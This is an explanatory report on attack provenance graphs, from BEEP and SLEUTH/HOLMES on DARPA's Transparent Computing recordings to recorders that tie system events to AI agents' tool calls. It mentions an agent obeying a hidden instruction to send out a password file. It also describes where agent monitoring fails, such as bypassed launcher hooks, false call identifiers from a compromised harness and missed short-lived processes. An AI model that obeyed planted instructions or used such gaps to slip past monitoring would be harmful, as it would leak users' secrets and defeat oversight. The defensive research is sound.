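One unrelated invoice is easy to dismiss, but a real upload service might run for weeks and read thousands of files. Every read would come before the upload and pass the time test, and the search would then trace where each file came from. The underlying assumption, stated in *ProTracer* (Ma, Zhang and Xu, 2016), is that each output of a long-running process might depend on all of its earlier inputs. A recorder that captures only system calls needs this assumption because it has no record of what happens inside the process. The resulting growth in false links is called dependency explosion, and according to Shao and colleagues it often produces graphs of more than a million edges.

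In *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition*, Lee, Zhang and Xu used a provenance graph to trace a staged attack. A user kept an email program and the Firefox browser open for 29 minutes, visiting 11 websites and receiving 14 emails. One email contained a malicious link. The user clicked it, Firefox downloaded a program, and the program opened a backdoor. A backward search from the backdoor correctly reached Firefox, but Firefox had more than 200 network connections, and any of them could have been the source of the download. The graph had 354 edges.

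The connection closest in time to a download may not be its source, because Firefox puts file writes in a queue and carries them out later. Here the closest connection was to Google, and 21 harmless connections were active between the visit to the malicious page and the write. Lee and colleagues also tried an existing method that cuts a process into segments at each network read. It reduced the graph to 145 edges, but it broke the path to the malicious email.

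#### Splitting a process into units

Lee and colleagues' system, BEEP, divides a process by task. They studied 94 long-running programs, including web servers, browsers and text editors, and found that all of them spend their time in loops that wait for a task, handle it and wait again. BEEP treats each pass through a loop as a separate unit and assumes that an output depends only on the inputs to the same unit. Some tasks move from one unit to another, as Firefox's queued writes do, so BEEP also looks for the places in memory where this happens. It finds the loops and the handovers by running the program on sample inputs, then inserts markers in the program to report them.

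BEEP reduced the graph of the Firefox attack from 354 edges to 23, and the smaller graph still contained the malicious email and website. The markers slowed programs by less than 1.4%. If the upload service in the running example handled one file per pass, the invoice and the report would be in different units and the false link would disappear.

This approach requires modifying each long-running program in advance, and the sample runs can miss a handover, which would leave a true link out of the graph. Irshad and colleagues therefore search the program's code for data that several threads share instead. *MPI* also avoids sample runs, by having developers mark the structures that correspond to tasks, such as browser tabs. These methods help little if an attacker has taken over the program, because a compromised program can report false boundaries, as Inam and colleagues note.

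This method is hard to apply to agents. A harness also runs in a loop, with model output and tool calls in each round, but the conversation carries over between rounds, so a web page that the agent read in round 3 can influence a command in round 30. If BEEP's rule treated each round as a separate unit, it would cut links that may be real. Treating the whole session as one unit is closer to the truth, but every command would then depend on everything the agent had read, which leaves the investigator with most of the original problem.

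#### Combining logging with tainting

Tainting attaches labels to sources of data and passes them on as the data moves. ProTracer does this for whole files and units of work, and writes a log entry only when data leaves a process, for instance when the process writes a file or sends a packet.

In the running example, when Python reads the key file, ProTracer adds "key file" to the labels on that unit of work and logs nothing. When Python writes the report, ProTracer logs the write along with the unit's labels. The upload service's unit gets the report's labels when it reads the report, so the log entry for the upload includes "key file" as a possible source.

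This saves space because a lot of activity never leaves a process or ends up in temporary files that no other program reads. In tests lasting more than three months, ProTracer produced about 13 MB of log data a day, less than 1.28% of BEEP's volume. But its precision comes from dividing processes into units, as BEEP does. Without units, the upload service would collect the labels of everything it had ever read, including the invoice. Even with units, a label on the report means only that the key could have reached it.

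#### Reducing the graph

Other methods discard events that seem redundant. If Python reads the key file in a hundred small pieces, the log contains a hundred nearly identical edges. Causality Preserving Reduction merges them as long as the file received no new data in between. Dependency Preserved Reduction goes further and drops any edge that a search doesn't need to find the same ancestors. An investigator may then get the right list of files and processes but lose the event that directly connected two of them.

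Inam and colleagues tested eight log-reduction methods on public recordings from a US military research programme. The best single method removed 87.3% of the log, and all eight together removed only 90.7%, because they mostly discard the same events. They can also discard important events. The original version of one method, LogGC, deleted the network activity of closed connections, which in the running example could include the upload.

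Reduced logs take less space and are faster to search, but reduction does little to remove false links. The two methods that preserve dependencies preserve false ones as well as true ones, and both would keep the invoice.

BackTracker's filters remove more by ignoring a few system files that nearly every login or shell reads and writes, and by hiding helper processes and any file that no process changed during the logged period. These filters produced the 28-event graph of the 2003 break-in. King and Chen reasoned that an intruder can't have tampered with a file that nobody changed. That makes sense for finding how someone got in, but hiding unchanged files would be a mistake when investigating what got out. Nobody changed the key file or the build script between 14:02 and 14:40, so BackTracker would hide both.

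Recent systems use language models to choose which events to keep. *Minos* (2026) defines the goal as the smallest set of events that are both ancestors of the suspicious event and relevant to the attack, and has several AI agents search for it. *SherAgent* (2026) has a language model query and filter the log in repeated rounds, partly because an ordinary search stalls when the log is missing a link. A log with times can establish ancestry but doesn't record relevance, so a person or model that removes the invoice from the graph has to justify doing so with other evidence, such as the contents of the upload or how the service works.

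## What did DARPA's Transparent Computing programme show?

To test whether provenance graphs can explain an attack, researchers need recordings of attacks whose steps are already known. The recordings they use most come from Transparent Computing, a programme run by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. In five exercises over about four years, a red team (security professionals playing the attackers) broke into machines that research teams were monitoring.

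The programme addressed advanced persistent threats, intruders who work slowly inside a network and can go unnoticed for years. Keromytis (2018), in *DARPA Transparent Computing Program Data Release*, wrote that they go unnoticed because computers reveal so little of their internal workings. Each of an intruder's actions may look legitimate on its own, so the programme aimed to record how programs, files and connections influence one another, and to use those links to reconstruct attacks.

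Five teams built recorders, and other teams wrote software to detect and reconstruct attacks. According to *Know the Normal, Track the Attack* (2026), a later study that uses the recorders' data, CADETS ran on FreeBSD, THEIA on Linux and ClearScope on Android. TRACE also ran on Linux, and FiveDirections ran on Windows. The recorders converted their output to a common data format, so an analysis team could read records from any of these operating systems.

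The third exercise took place in April 2018. It began with a period of scripted harmless activity that everyone knew about. The red team then took control of the test network while harmless activity continued. The red team attacked only on weekdays between about 9 am and 5 pm, so that the analysis teams could have people watching. Afterwards, the analysts had extra time to look for anything they had missed. The last exercise ran from 8 to 17 May 2019, according to a dataset catalogue by the German research group FKIE-CAD.

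DARPA published recordings from these exercises, along with the red team's account of its attacks. Keromytis warned that the data came from research prototypes and was "practically guaranteed to be imperfect".

### The first exercise, on one Linux machine

In the first exercise, TRACE monitored a Linux machine for four days. Irshad and colleagues report that it recorded 47 kinds of system call and produced 111 GB of data containing about 1.49 billion events. The machine had an old, vulnerable version of Firefox and a kernel module that simulated a second weakness that a program could use to gain administrator rights.

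The red team carried out three attacks. In the first, Firefox visited a compromised website, which took over the browser process and used it to download and run a program. The program connected to the attackers, who used it to collect information about the user, the machine and the network. The second attack started in the same way, but the downloaded program also gained administrator rights and changed the system's password files. In the third, the attackers logged in remotely with stolen credentials, installed their own remote-login server, and later returned through it to collect information.

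Irshad and colleagues divide the three attacks into 17 stages, and TRACE's data contained evidence of 15. The two missing stages were the collection of information in the third attack and its transfer to the attackers. TRACE also did not record the takeover of Firefox, which happened inside the browser's memory. It recorded only a request for memory that could hold runnable code and what the browser did next.

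Three teams analysed the data. Each of the 15 recorded stages was found by at least one team, but none by all three, and one team found no part of the third attack.

### What TRACE recorded, and at what cost

Like BEEP, TRACE splits long-running programs into units. Linux's audit log doesn't record how parts of a program pass data to each other in memory, so Firefox had to be modified to report this. At first, it reported every read and write of memory that its threads shared. This added an average of 452% to the running time and 3,984% to the space required on three browser benchmarks. In later versions, Firefox worked out the links between units itself and reported only the last link between any two. This reduced the extra time to 18% and the extra space to 10%. These figures cover only the changes to Firefox. The shorter record also no longer guarantees the exact order of all events.

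TRACE can also join the records of several machines. Each machine stores its own graph. When two machines communicate, both derive the same identifier from the connection's start time, addresses and port numbers, so an analyst can match the two ends later. The analyst can then start from a corrupted file and trace its origin and effects across the whole company.

In the fourth exercise, however, the red team broke into one machine and used it to enter another, and the connection between the two machines was missing from the data.

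| Exercise | Attacks on TRACE's machines | Stages carried out | Stages in TRACE's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 17 | 15 |
| 2 | 4 | 21 | 15 |
| 3 | 4 | 21 | 17 |
| 4 | 8 | 41 | 30 |

That makes 77 of 100 stages in the first four exercises, slightly below the "over 80%" that Irshad and colleagues report for all five. The gaps had several causes. In the second exercise, the red team suspected that somebody had set TRACE to ignore the wrong users or processes. In the fourth, attackers inserted code into the remote-login service with a system call that TRACE did not yet record. In another attack, they gained administrator rights and shut down the recorder before collecting their data.

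Teams could also miss evidence that was in the data. In the fifth exercise, the only team to analyse TRACE's data detected one of 14 stages, although the overall figure of over 80% implies that most of the 14 were in the data.

### SLEUTH and HOLMES

The best-known analysis systems from the programme are SLEUTH and HOLMES, which share several developers. Both raise their own alarms and then draw a small graph of the attack.

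*SLEUTH* (Hossain, Milajerdi and colleagues, 2018) attaches two kinds of label to files, processes and connections, one for how trustworthy they are and one for how confidential. Data from an unfamiliar network address gets the trust label "unknown", while files already on the machine count as trustworthy. The labels spread with the data, and by default an output gets the lowest trust and the highest confidentiality of its inputs.

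A process has separate trust labels for its code and its data. A browser that reads an unfamiliar web page is then still trusted code, although its data is untrusted. SLEUTH raises an alarm in four situations:

- a process runs code that is less trusted than its own
- less trusted code changes a more trusted file
- untrusted code makes a file or a piece of memory executable
- untrusted code sends out confidential data

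SLEUTH searches backwards from the alarms for the lowest-weight path to an untrusted source. Steps between trusted items have a high weight, so the search avoids them. A forward search from the source then finds the effects of the attack.

Hossain and colleagues tested SLEUTH on recordings of eight attacks against Windows, Linux and FreeBSD machines, covering 358 hours and about 73 million events. Some file names match those in Irshad and colleagues' account of the first exercise, so these were probably the same attacks. The SLEUTH team knew only the attackers' broad aims and had to submit its findings before the red team released its account, which makes this a stronger test than most. SLEUTH correctly identified 174 of the programs, files and connections involved and missed two because nobody had marked the relevant files as sensitive. These counts exclude some activity that the recorders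 did not capture.

In the largest recording, SLEUTH reduced 38.5 million events to 130. The average reduction across the eight attacks was about 55,000-fold, and most of it came from the trust labels. The forward search shrank the log about fivefold with a single trust label per process, and about 1,300-fold with separate labels for code and data. The remaining reduction came from merging repeated events and removing side branches. The Linux recordings also marked the boundaries between units, but Hossain and colleagues found this information too inconsistent to use, so unit splitting did not contribute to SLEUTH's results.

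SLEUTH raised no false alarms on four ordinary Linux servers over three to five days, although software updates replaced thousands of program files. Its developers had first added a rule to trust the standard update tool. In one of the eight attacks, however, the red team counted 21 items that SLEUTH had wrongly included. These came from testing and administration after the exercise, which were recorded because somebody had forgotten to switch off the recorder. Hossain and colleagues leave them out of their error count, but an investigator would probably count them, since administrators also work on real machines.

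*HOLMES* (Milajerdi, Gjomemo and colleagues, 2018) looks for the typical course of an intrusion, which it divides into seven stages: breaking in, gaining a foothold, gaining administrator rights, exploring the machine, moving to other machines, stealing data or doing damage, and covering tracks. Rules match events to these stages, and most apply only if the graph connects the event to an earlier stage. For example, starting a shell counts as a foothold only if a suspected break-in could have influenced the process that started it.

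HOLMES then calculates a threat score for each connected group of matches:

score = s₁^w₁ × s₂^w₂ × … × s₇^w₇, where wᵢ = (10 + i)/10

Here sᵢ is the severity of the worst match in stage i. It is 2 for low, 6 for moderate, 8 for high and 10 for critical, or 1 if nothing matched. The weights make later stages count slightly more. One attack had a critical match in stage 1, a moderate one in stage 2 and high ones in stages 4 and 6, so its score was 10^1.1 × 6^1.2 × 8^1.4 × 8^1.6, or about 55,300.

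On recordings of nine attacks on seven machines, HOLMES gave the attacks scores between 608 and 4.6 million and never scored harmless activity above 338. This clean separation is less impressive than it looks, because Milajerdi and colleagues chose the threshold after seeing the scores. HOLMES also reduced the number of edges by a factor of 1,875.

The HOLMES team then ran a two-week live test with the threshold fixed at 1,378 and no knowledge of the red team's plans. They observed no missed attacks, but HOLMES raised false alarms when administrators logged in remotely from unfamiliar addresses. A further two weeks of harmless activity produced no false alarms. The new threshold would have missed the weakest of the earlier attacks, an incomplete one that scored 608.

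### Reconstructing an attack from a known alert

SLEUTH and HOLMES both detect attacks and reconstruct them once an investigator has a suspicious event to start from. These tasks need separate evidence, and later research supports reconstruction much better than detection.

*Minos*, published in July 2026, provides detailed evidence on reconstruction. It uses a group of AI agents to carry out the backward search. A planning agent guesses what the attacker did earlier, and another agent turns the guess into a database query. The second agent counts the matching events before fetching any. If there are more than 50, the planner has to narrow the question, which prevents busy processes from returning too many events. For each event retrieved, one agent argues that it was part of the attack, another argues that it was harmless, and a third decides. A memory agent keeps a summary of the attack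 so far and a list of the stages already found.

In tests on 14 attacks from five datasets, Minos on average found 92% of the attack events, and 64% of the events it reported belonged to the attack (its precision). Three of the datasets, containing eight of the attacks, came from Transparent Computing. Minos's graphs averaged 35 edges, compared with 24 in the correct graphs. DepImpact, a conventional method that passes suspicion scores back through the graph, found 66% of the attack events with a precision of 24%. A single AI agent with the same tools found 40% with a precision of 15%, so using separate agents mattered more than using a language model.

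A search took about 21 minutes on average, which is slow for software but faster than an analyst. Minos did worst on a CADETS attack, where it found only 75% of the events because it stopped searching after misidentifying the beginning of the attack.

Each search started from the last malicious event in the correct answer. In practice, the first alert may be wrong or come from the middle of an attack, and the developers list this dependence on a good alert as a limitation. The language model may also have seen descriptions of the older attacks in its training data, since DARPA published the red team's account of the third exercise in 2018. So Minos is good evidence that an investigator with the right starting point can recover most of an attack, with about one wrong event for every two correct ones.

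### Detecting attacks without an alert

Since DARPA released the recordings, researchers have used them to develop many detectors. Most learn what normal activity looks like and flag deviations. Their published scores are often close to perfect, but there are good reasons to doubt those scores.

The recordings contain a lot of data but few attacks. TRACE's machines faced a total of 22 attacks across the five exercises, and at least half of those began in Firefox. *A Benign Activity Extraction Method for Malignant Activity Identification using Data Provenance* (2025) used 28.3 GB of THEIA's recordings from the third exercise and 295.8 GB from the fifth. Nearly all such data is harmless activity. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About Logs*, Liu, Inam and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers often know little about this harmless activity because they only check whether the attacks are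 realistic.

The harmless activity can be very repetitive. Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, counted nearly 225,000 processes in CADETS's data from the third exercise but only 130 different commands. *GRASP* (2026) defends this repetition, arguing that activity on real servers and industrial machines is repetitive too, and that a detector can't learn what is normal without repetition. That may be right for such machines, but it doesn't describe a developer's laptop well.

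It's also unclear which events belong to the attacks. The red team's account describes its actions but doesn't label each file and process, so researchers have drawn up their own lists of malicious items. *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (2026) found that the most comprehensive published list left out several documented attacks, including a phishing email with a malicious attachment. *Where the Numbers Come From* (Moon, Kim and Pyeon, 2026) compared two lists for the same CADETS recording, one with 12,852 items and the other with 46. The same alarms from a detector called MAGIC had a precision of 94.4% when checked against one list and below 0.1% against the other.

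Moon and colleagues also examined the code of nine detectors. Four used the attack labels in the test data to choose a model or set a threshold, which a company could not do with an attack it hadn't discovered yet. The scoring could be misleading too. One detector, ThreaTrace, had a precision of 93.8% on CADETS, but only seven of its 994 alarms were for anything on its own list of malicious items. The scoring method also gave credit for malicious items up to two steps away from an alarm.

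Guerra and colleagues repeated the comparison with audited labels and without using test data to tune the detectors. They added a simple rule that flags any process whose program name or path did not appear in the training data. At the chosen thresholds, this rule had a higher F1 than every learned detector on all four recordings. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision with the share of the attack found. The rule's F1 was still only 0.006 to 0.273, and an attacker who used only programs already in the training data would evade it.

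Their results also show that a detector can raise a correct alarm and still be of little use to an investigator. On CADETS, 88% of the processes flagged by a detector called Velox belonged to the attack, but it missed nearly all of the attack's other processes, so its F1 was only 0.007. The one encouraging result came from THEIA, whose records describe processes and files most completely. Their own detector would have reached an F1 of 0.62 there with a lower threshold, so more detailed records may help more than better algorithms.

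#### A test on company data

Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Should We Need to Go*, tested five detectors on data from customers of a large technology company's security services, which covered about 5,000 Windows users and 10,000 Linux users. In March 2026 they reported results for two real attacks.

In the first, criminals had taken over more than 2,000 cloud machines to mine cryptocurrency. They disguised their program as part of the database software and encoded their commands to hide what they did. In the second, an intruder was stealing information from a Windows machine and had been there since before monitoring began. A detector trained on such a machine may learn to treat the intruder's activity as normal. SLEUTH's design explicitly excludes this case because it assumes the machine is clean at the start.

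Xiao and colleagues measured the chance that a detector rates a random malicious item as more suspicious than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 50%. The five detectors averaged 61% on the mining attack and 57% on the information theft. The best, Nodlink, exceeded 90% on both. On the mining attack it found 86% of the malicious processes, but it also raised 39,830 false alarms on a single machine. The most cautious, Orthrus, raised 18 alarms, half of them correct, and missed 31,720 malicious items.

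The detectors also did worse on machines other than the one they were trained on, and when moved between Windows and Linux. On a machine whose activity changed daily, three of the five flagged more than 23% of harmless items. Real activity varies much more than the activity in DARPA's data. In the data from the third exercise, over 96% of processes had logs in which less than 20% of entries were unfamiliar. On a real machine, that was true of only about 65% of processes, and about a fifth were completely unfamiliar. Grouping similar alarms reduced Nodlink's false alarm rate from about 25% to 10%.

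The study tested each real attack on only one machine. It also used a rule-based system to find the attacks, so it may have missed stealthier ones. Still, it is the best available evidence on how these detectors work outside DARPA's exercises, and it suggests that a company can't yet rely on them to discover an attack.

### What carries over to AI agents

The exercises predate today's AI agents, but much of what they showed about recording also applies to agents. The kernel records the same events whether a person or a language model chose the command. A backward search from a suspicious upload works the same way, and gaps like TRACE's would be just as harmful.

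The detection rules treat outside control of a machine as a sign of attack, but a coding agent normally receives text from an outside model, writes a program and runs it. Unless someone has marked the model's address as trusted, SLEUTH's rules label that program as untrusted and raise an alarm when it runs. If the address is marked as trusted, a harmful program from the same model looks as trustworthy as a useful one.

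In the "make test" example, SLEUTH's default rules would probably raise no alarm, because make, Python and the upload service are all trusted programs and the rule about confidential data applies only to untrusted code. HOLMES would probably raise one. It would treat data from an unfamiliar model host as a low-severity break-in, the shell as a moderate foothold, the key file as moderate exploration and the upload as a high-severity theft. The score is 2^1.1 × 6^1.2 × 6^1.4 × 8^1.6, or about 6,300, well above the live threshold of 1,378. But an agent could get the same score by following a developer's request to read a protected settings file and send part of it to its model host. The same weakness produced the false alarms about administrators, who also control a machine from elsewhere.

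Minos could have a related problem because it relies on its list of attack stages to decide where to look and when to stop. Without that list, its precision fell from 64% to 28%. An agent that leaks a key by accident doesn't go through those stages, and nobody has tested whether Minos or a similar system can reconstruct an accident.

The exercises also didn't test whether investigators could tell whose instructions a program was following. The red team had written down what it did, so nobody had to decide whether a command came from a user, a malicious web page or a model's own mistake. The DARPA recordings contain no prompts or tool calls, so they can't show how reliably an investigator could match a process to the tool call that started it.

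## How are system events tied back to an agent's action?

DARPA's recordings contained no tool calls, but several research groups have since built recorders for AI agents that capture both the model's requests and the operating system's events. In the "make test" example, such a recorder has to establish that the tool call started shell process 4212, even though the call doesn't include a process number and no tool call appears in the kernel's events. It also has to connect the agent to the upload service, which the harness didn't start and which sent the report 15 minutes later.

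These jobs need different evidence. To match a call with a process, an investigator has to compare records from two separate sources and decide whether they describe the same event. Connecting the shell with the upload service requires only the operating system's events, as in any provenance graph. A recorder can support one of these jobs well without supporting the other at all.

*AgentCgroup* (2026), a study of the computing resources that coding agents use, describes the simplest case for matching processes to tool calls, in which the harness starts a separate process for each call. If the harness runs one command at a time, each new child process belongs to the latest call. Matching is harder when several agents share one process or when a harness runs several commands at once. A harness may also reuse an existing process for a later call, so that no new process appears. Harnesses also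 start processes that no model requested, such as the logging script that Elastic attached to Cursor, which runs just before each shell command.

### Matching by ancestry, timing and content

AgentSight, the 2025 system, gets the model's requests from its encrypted messages with the harness rather than from the harness's own log. A recorder on the network would capture only unreadable data, so AgentSight copies the text inside the harness's encryption library, which holds it in readable form just before encrypting a request and just after decrypting a reply. It does this by attaching eBPF programs to two of the library's functions, SSL_write and SSL_read. It also reassembles replies, which models often send in small pieces.

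Other eBPF programs record kernel events from the agent and its descendants. They discard events from all other processes, which keeps the volume down.

AgentSight then joins the two streams using three signals. It checks whether a system event came from the agent's process or a descendant, whether it occurred within a short window (100 to 500 milliseconds) after a model reply, and whether a file name, web address or command in the reply also appears in the arguments of a system call.

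In the running example, the model's reply contains "make test", and a shell starts with that text in its arguments, so the two are a good match. Python reads the key file several seconds later. The reply doesn't mention that file, so only ancestry connects the read to the reply. Python descends from the shell, so its events are assigned to the same call as the shell. If the shell is matched to the wrong call, everything descended from it is too.

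Timing is the weakest signal. If the developer takes 20 seconds to answer the harness's permission prompt, the shell starts long after the matching window has closed. Timing can also produce false matches. A logging script like Elastic's is a child of the harness and runs at about the right moment, so only its content shows that it didn't come from one of the model's tool calls.

The signals show that an event followed a reply, came from the right family of processes and resembled the request. This is weaker evidence than Zheng and colleagues claim when they write that the signals together "definitively establish causal relationships". For example, if two subagents in one harness both request "make test" within 200 milliseconds, both shells will have the same parent, the same arguments and start times that fit either request. The three signals aren't enough to tell which request started which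 shell.

Zheng and colleagues didn't measure how many of AgentSight's links were correct. Their evidence is three case studies: an agent that followed a hidden instruction to send out a password file, a research agent that kept repeating a failing search, and six coding agents that delayed one another by locking files. In each case, a second language model used the joined record to explain the problem. That shows the record was useful, but the second model relied on AgentSight's links without checking them independently. The test with six agents produced 3,153 events and would have been a good opportunity to check whether each event was linked to the right agent.

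AgentSight's overhead is much better documented. Zheng and colleagues ran three tasks with Claude Code, each three times with AgentSight and three times without. AgentSight increased the running time by 3.4% for understanding a code repository, 4.9% for writing code and 0.4% for compiling a project, an average of 2.9%. Bao and colleagues later repeated similar tasks five times each on another machine with a newer version of Claude Code. They measured increases of 4.5%, 2.5% and 1.7%, which also average 2.9%. The individual figures are less reliable than the matching averages suggest, because the number of model replies and the time they take vary from run to run.

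The method also doesn't work with every agent. Claude Code has the encryption library built into its own program file, so AgentSight has to locate the functions there. According to the documentation for AgentSight 1.0.29, it can't trace Cursor with eBPF, partly because Cursor exchanges messages with its servers in a binary format. AgentSight reads Cursor's local session files instead, but those are the agent's own records, so an investigator loses the independent account of what the model requested.

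### Linking a call only when one process fits

ExecWeave deals with ambiguity by leaving the link out. If exactly one recorded process fits a tool call, it links them. If no process fits, or more than one does, it makes no link. Wong and Chen write the rule as:

φ(s) = r if K(s) = {r}, and otherwise φ(s) = ⊥

Here s is a command in a tool call, K(s) is the set of recorded processes that fit it, and ⊥ means no link.

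The search for a matching process starts at the time of the tool call and ends three seconds later by default, or sooner if the harness reports a result or another command. A process can match the call by its program name, the beginning of its command line, or its exact arguments. The last test is loose enough that a process running "npm test" could match the call "make test", because both have the single argument "test".

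ExecWeave gives each link a score between 0.80 and 0.95 that reflects how the process matched. The score isn't a probability, and ExecWeave doesn't use it to choose between candidates. ExecWeave labels every such link as inferred and not causal.

The rule can discard links that a person would find obvious. In large projects, Make often starts more copies of itself to build subfolders. Two Make processes would then match "make test", and ExecWeave would probably create no link, even though the process tree would show that one started the other.

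Wong and Chen also grade the evidence for each link:

| Grade | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A | A recorded system call, with the link marked as causal |
| B | A periodic snapshot of processes, with the link marked as causal |
| C | An observation from the same session that doesn't establish a cause |
| D | An inference, such as a match between a call and a process |
| U | Missing or unclassified evidence |

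ExecWeave gives each finding the grade of its weakest link. Suppose it has grade A evidence for every step from Make to the key file, but only a grade D inference connecting the agent's tool call to Make. The finding that Make's child read the key gets an A, while the finding that the tool call led to that read gets a D. This is a sensible way to present the evidence, since a graph that drew both kinds of link as identical lines would hide the difference. But a grade describes only how ExecWeave obtained a link and doesn't estimate how often such links are right.

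#### A unique match can be wrong

If two agents each run "make test" and the recorder misses one of the two Make processes, only one process fits, and ExecWeave may link it to the wrong agent's call. The rule protects against ambiguity only when the recorder has captured all the candidates.

Wong and Chen tested this with invented streams of events. When several processes fitted, ExecWeave made no link, whereas a version that always picked the nearest one in time made false links. When they removed the true process and left a single false candidate, ExecWeave linked that candidate. A much simpler rule that compared only the program's path did as well as the full version. Because the events were invented, these tests can't measure how often ExecWeave would make false links with real agents.

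ExecWeave's portable recorder, which works on Windows, macOS and Linux, can miss short-lived processes. It takes snapshots of processes and network connections at regular intervals, so it misses anything that starts and ends between two snapshots. If snapshots are T milliseconds apart and a process lasts L milliseconds, the chance of catching it should be about L/T, up to a maximum of 1.

Wong and Chen measured this by starting short-lived child processes at random moments, 30 times for each setting. The last column below shows the number predicted by L/T.

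| Intended duration | Measured duration | Time between snapshots | Processes seen, of 30 | L/T predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 16 ms | 20 ms | 18 | 25 |
| 5 ms | 16 ms | 500 ms | 0 | 1 |
| 25 ms | 36 ms | 50 ms | 17 | 22 |
| 50 ms | 61 ms | 100 ms | 21 | 18 |
| 250 ms | 263 ms | 500 ms | 13 | 16 |
| 500 ms | 513 ms | 500 ms | 30 | 30 |

The "5 ms" processes lasted about 16 ms because starting and stopping a process also takes time. The recorder usually did slightly worse than the formula predicts, perhaps because some snapshots came late. Many ordinary commands, such as one that prints a small key file, finish within a few milliseconds, so a recorder that takes snapshots half a second apart would almost always miss them.

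The portable recorder also can't identify which process changed a file. In the running example, it could record that the report had changed, but not that Python had changed it. On Linux, ExecWeave can instead use strace, which follows a process and its descendants and reports their system calls as they happen.

#### Why snapshots cost so much

Wong and Chen timed three tasks with and without the portable recorder. The tasks wrote, read and checked files and started child processes, and used no AI model.

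| Task | Median time without recorder | Median time with recorder | Median increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.09 s | 0.47 s | 409% |
| Medium | 1.29 s | 2.39 s | 85% |
| Long | 4.12 s | 6.69 s | 62% |

Much of the first figure comes from starting and stopping the recorder, since a fixed delay of 0.4 seconds is long compared with a 0.09-second task. But the recorder added about 2.6 seconds to the longest task, so the delay also grows as a task runs longer.

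A recorder that takes snapshots has to keep checking processes and connections even when nothing has changed. ExecWeave does this in a separate Python program, which also handles file-change notifications. An eBPF program runs only when an event occurs, and it can discard irrelevant events before copying the rest to another program. This probably explains most of the difference from AgentSight, although Wong and Chen didn't measure each cause separately.

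Wong and Chen's tasks were also harder on the recorder than AgentSight's because they had no pauses to wait for a model. A coding agent spends much of its time in such pauses, when a recorder can work without slowing the task, so the 62% to 409% range isn't a forecast for an ordinary agent session.

ExecWeave's one test with a real agent framework shows another limit of process records. The test ran a group chat in AutoGen with a small model on the same machine, and ExecWeave combined the framework's records with the operating system's. But all three links from agents to processes led to the same process. If that process had deleted a file, the kernel's record alone couldn't have shown which agent was responsible.

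### Recording the link when the command starts

An identifier that the harness passes to a new process is better evidence of which action caused a system event than a match made afterward. Anthropic's trace identifiers for Claude Code work this way, but Make and most build scripts don't use them.

ExecWeave 1.0.2, released on 27 November 2026, instead runs each shell call in its own cgroup, a Linux facility for managing processes as a group. A child process normally starts in its parent's cgroup, so the programs need no changes.

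A launcher with administrator rights opens a new group, or "lane", for each call. It records the call's identifier, the lane and the first process in a signed ledger. Each ledger entry depends on the one before it, so later changes are detectable. An eBPF sensor adds the lane's number to every event it records, and an auditor looks up that number in the ledger to find the call. If two agents run "make test" at the same moment, their processes are in different lanes, so the auditor can tell them apart without comparing names or times.

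This solves most of the matching problem, provided every call goes through the launcher. If someone bypasses the hook that sends calls there, the command has no lane of its own. The call identifier also comes from the harness or the hook, so a compromised harness could supply a false one. Background programs can also put events in the wrong lane. Some build tools leave a server running to speed up later builds. If call 1 starts the server and call 5 uses it, the server's work for call 5 appears in call 1's lane unless the operator has set up an explicit handover. Wong and Chen's published measurements are for an earlier version and don't test the lanes.

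A simpler version of the same idea identifies only the session. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, ran each agent session in its own container with its own copy of strace. A process in one container can't have a parent in another, and each strace copy writes to a separate log, so the log that contains an event identifies its session.

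Ten trials, each with three sessions running at once, tested whether events were matched to the right session. Each session put a unique tag in its commands, file paths and written data. None of the 8,240 recorded events had another session's tag, and a separate check of the kernel's own container records found no errors either. This is strong evidence that the container identifies which session an event came from, but it doesn't identify which tool call within the session started a given process. The method also doesn't cover agents running directly on a shared machine, agents built into desktop programs such as Cursor, or agents that were already running when recording began.

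None of these methods connects the agent to the upload service, because the service was already running before the agent's call, outside the agent's lane and container. AgentSight's filter would discard the service's events before matching began.

### Following effects through files

Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, address this second problem and leave out the first. Their recorder marks the agent's process and passes the marker on to processes and files that the agent could have influenced. It doesn't read prompts or tool calls. The marker moves under four rules:

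- When a marked process starts a child, the child gets the marker. A process also keeps its marker when it loads a different program.
- When a marked process successfully writes to a file, the file gets the marker.
- When an unmarked process successfully reads from a marked file, the process gets the marker.
- When a marked child process ends, its parent gets the marker.

Cui and colleagues express these rules in one formula:

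τ(t+1) = τ(t) ∨ (τ(t) ⊗ C(t))

Here τ(t) is a row of zeros and ones with one position for every process and file, where a 1 means that the item has the marker. C(t) is a table describing the event at time t. It is all zeros except for a single 1, in the row of the item that influence comes from and the column of the item it reaches. The symbol ⊗ is matrix multiplication with "and" in place of multiplication and "or" in place of addition, and ∨ means "or". An item has the marker after an event if it already had it, or if the event brought it influence from an item that had the marker.

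Applied to "make test", with only the harness marked at the start, the formula gives:

| Event | Position of the 1 in C | Item that gains the marker |
|---|---|---|
| Harness starts shell | harness, shell | Shell |
| Shell starts Make | shell, Make | Make |
| Make starts Python | Make, Python | Python |
| Python reads key file | key file, Python | None |
| Python writes report | Python, report | Report |
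| Upload service reads report | report, upload service | Upload service |

The marker reaches the upload service even though the service isn't descended from the agent. The key file never gets it, because the marker means "the agent could have influenced this" and the agent didn't change the key. An investigator who wants to know whether secret data reached the service would need another marker that starts from the key file.

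#### The test against Langfuse

Cui and colleagues compared Agent-Warden with Langfuse, a platform that records the steps an agent application reports. In their test, the agent started a script that wrote a temporary file and renamed it. A monitoring script that the agent hadn't started used the standard program "cat" to read the renamed file. The last item in the chain was the monitoring script's log, monitor.log.

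Langfuse recorded the agent application's steps, but its trace didn't continue to the monitoring script. Agent-Warden recovered the whole chain. The rename didn't break the chain because Agent-Warden, like BackTracker, doesn't identify files by name. Agent-Warden doesn't track pipes, the direct channels through which one program passes its output to another, but the chain stayed intact because the fourth rule passed cat's marker to the monitoring script when cat ended.

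The comparison shows a difference in coverage rather than a defect in Langfuse. Cui and colleagues point out that Langfuse can connect programs that pass on a shared trace identifier, and they deliberately left the monitoring script unchanged. Langfuse also recorded the prompts and model calls, which Agent-Warden doesn't try to capture. In this test, an investigator would need Langfuse to learn what the agent was asked to do and Agent-Warden to learn where the file went.

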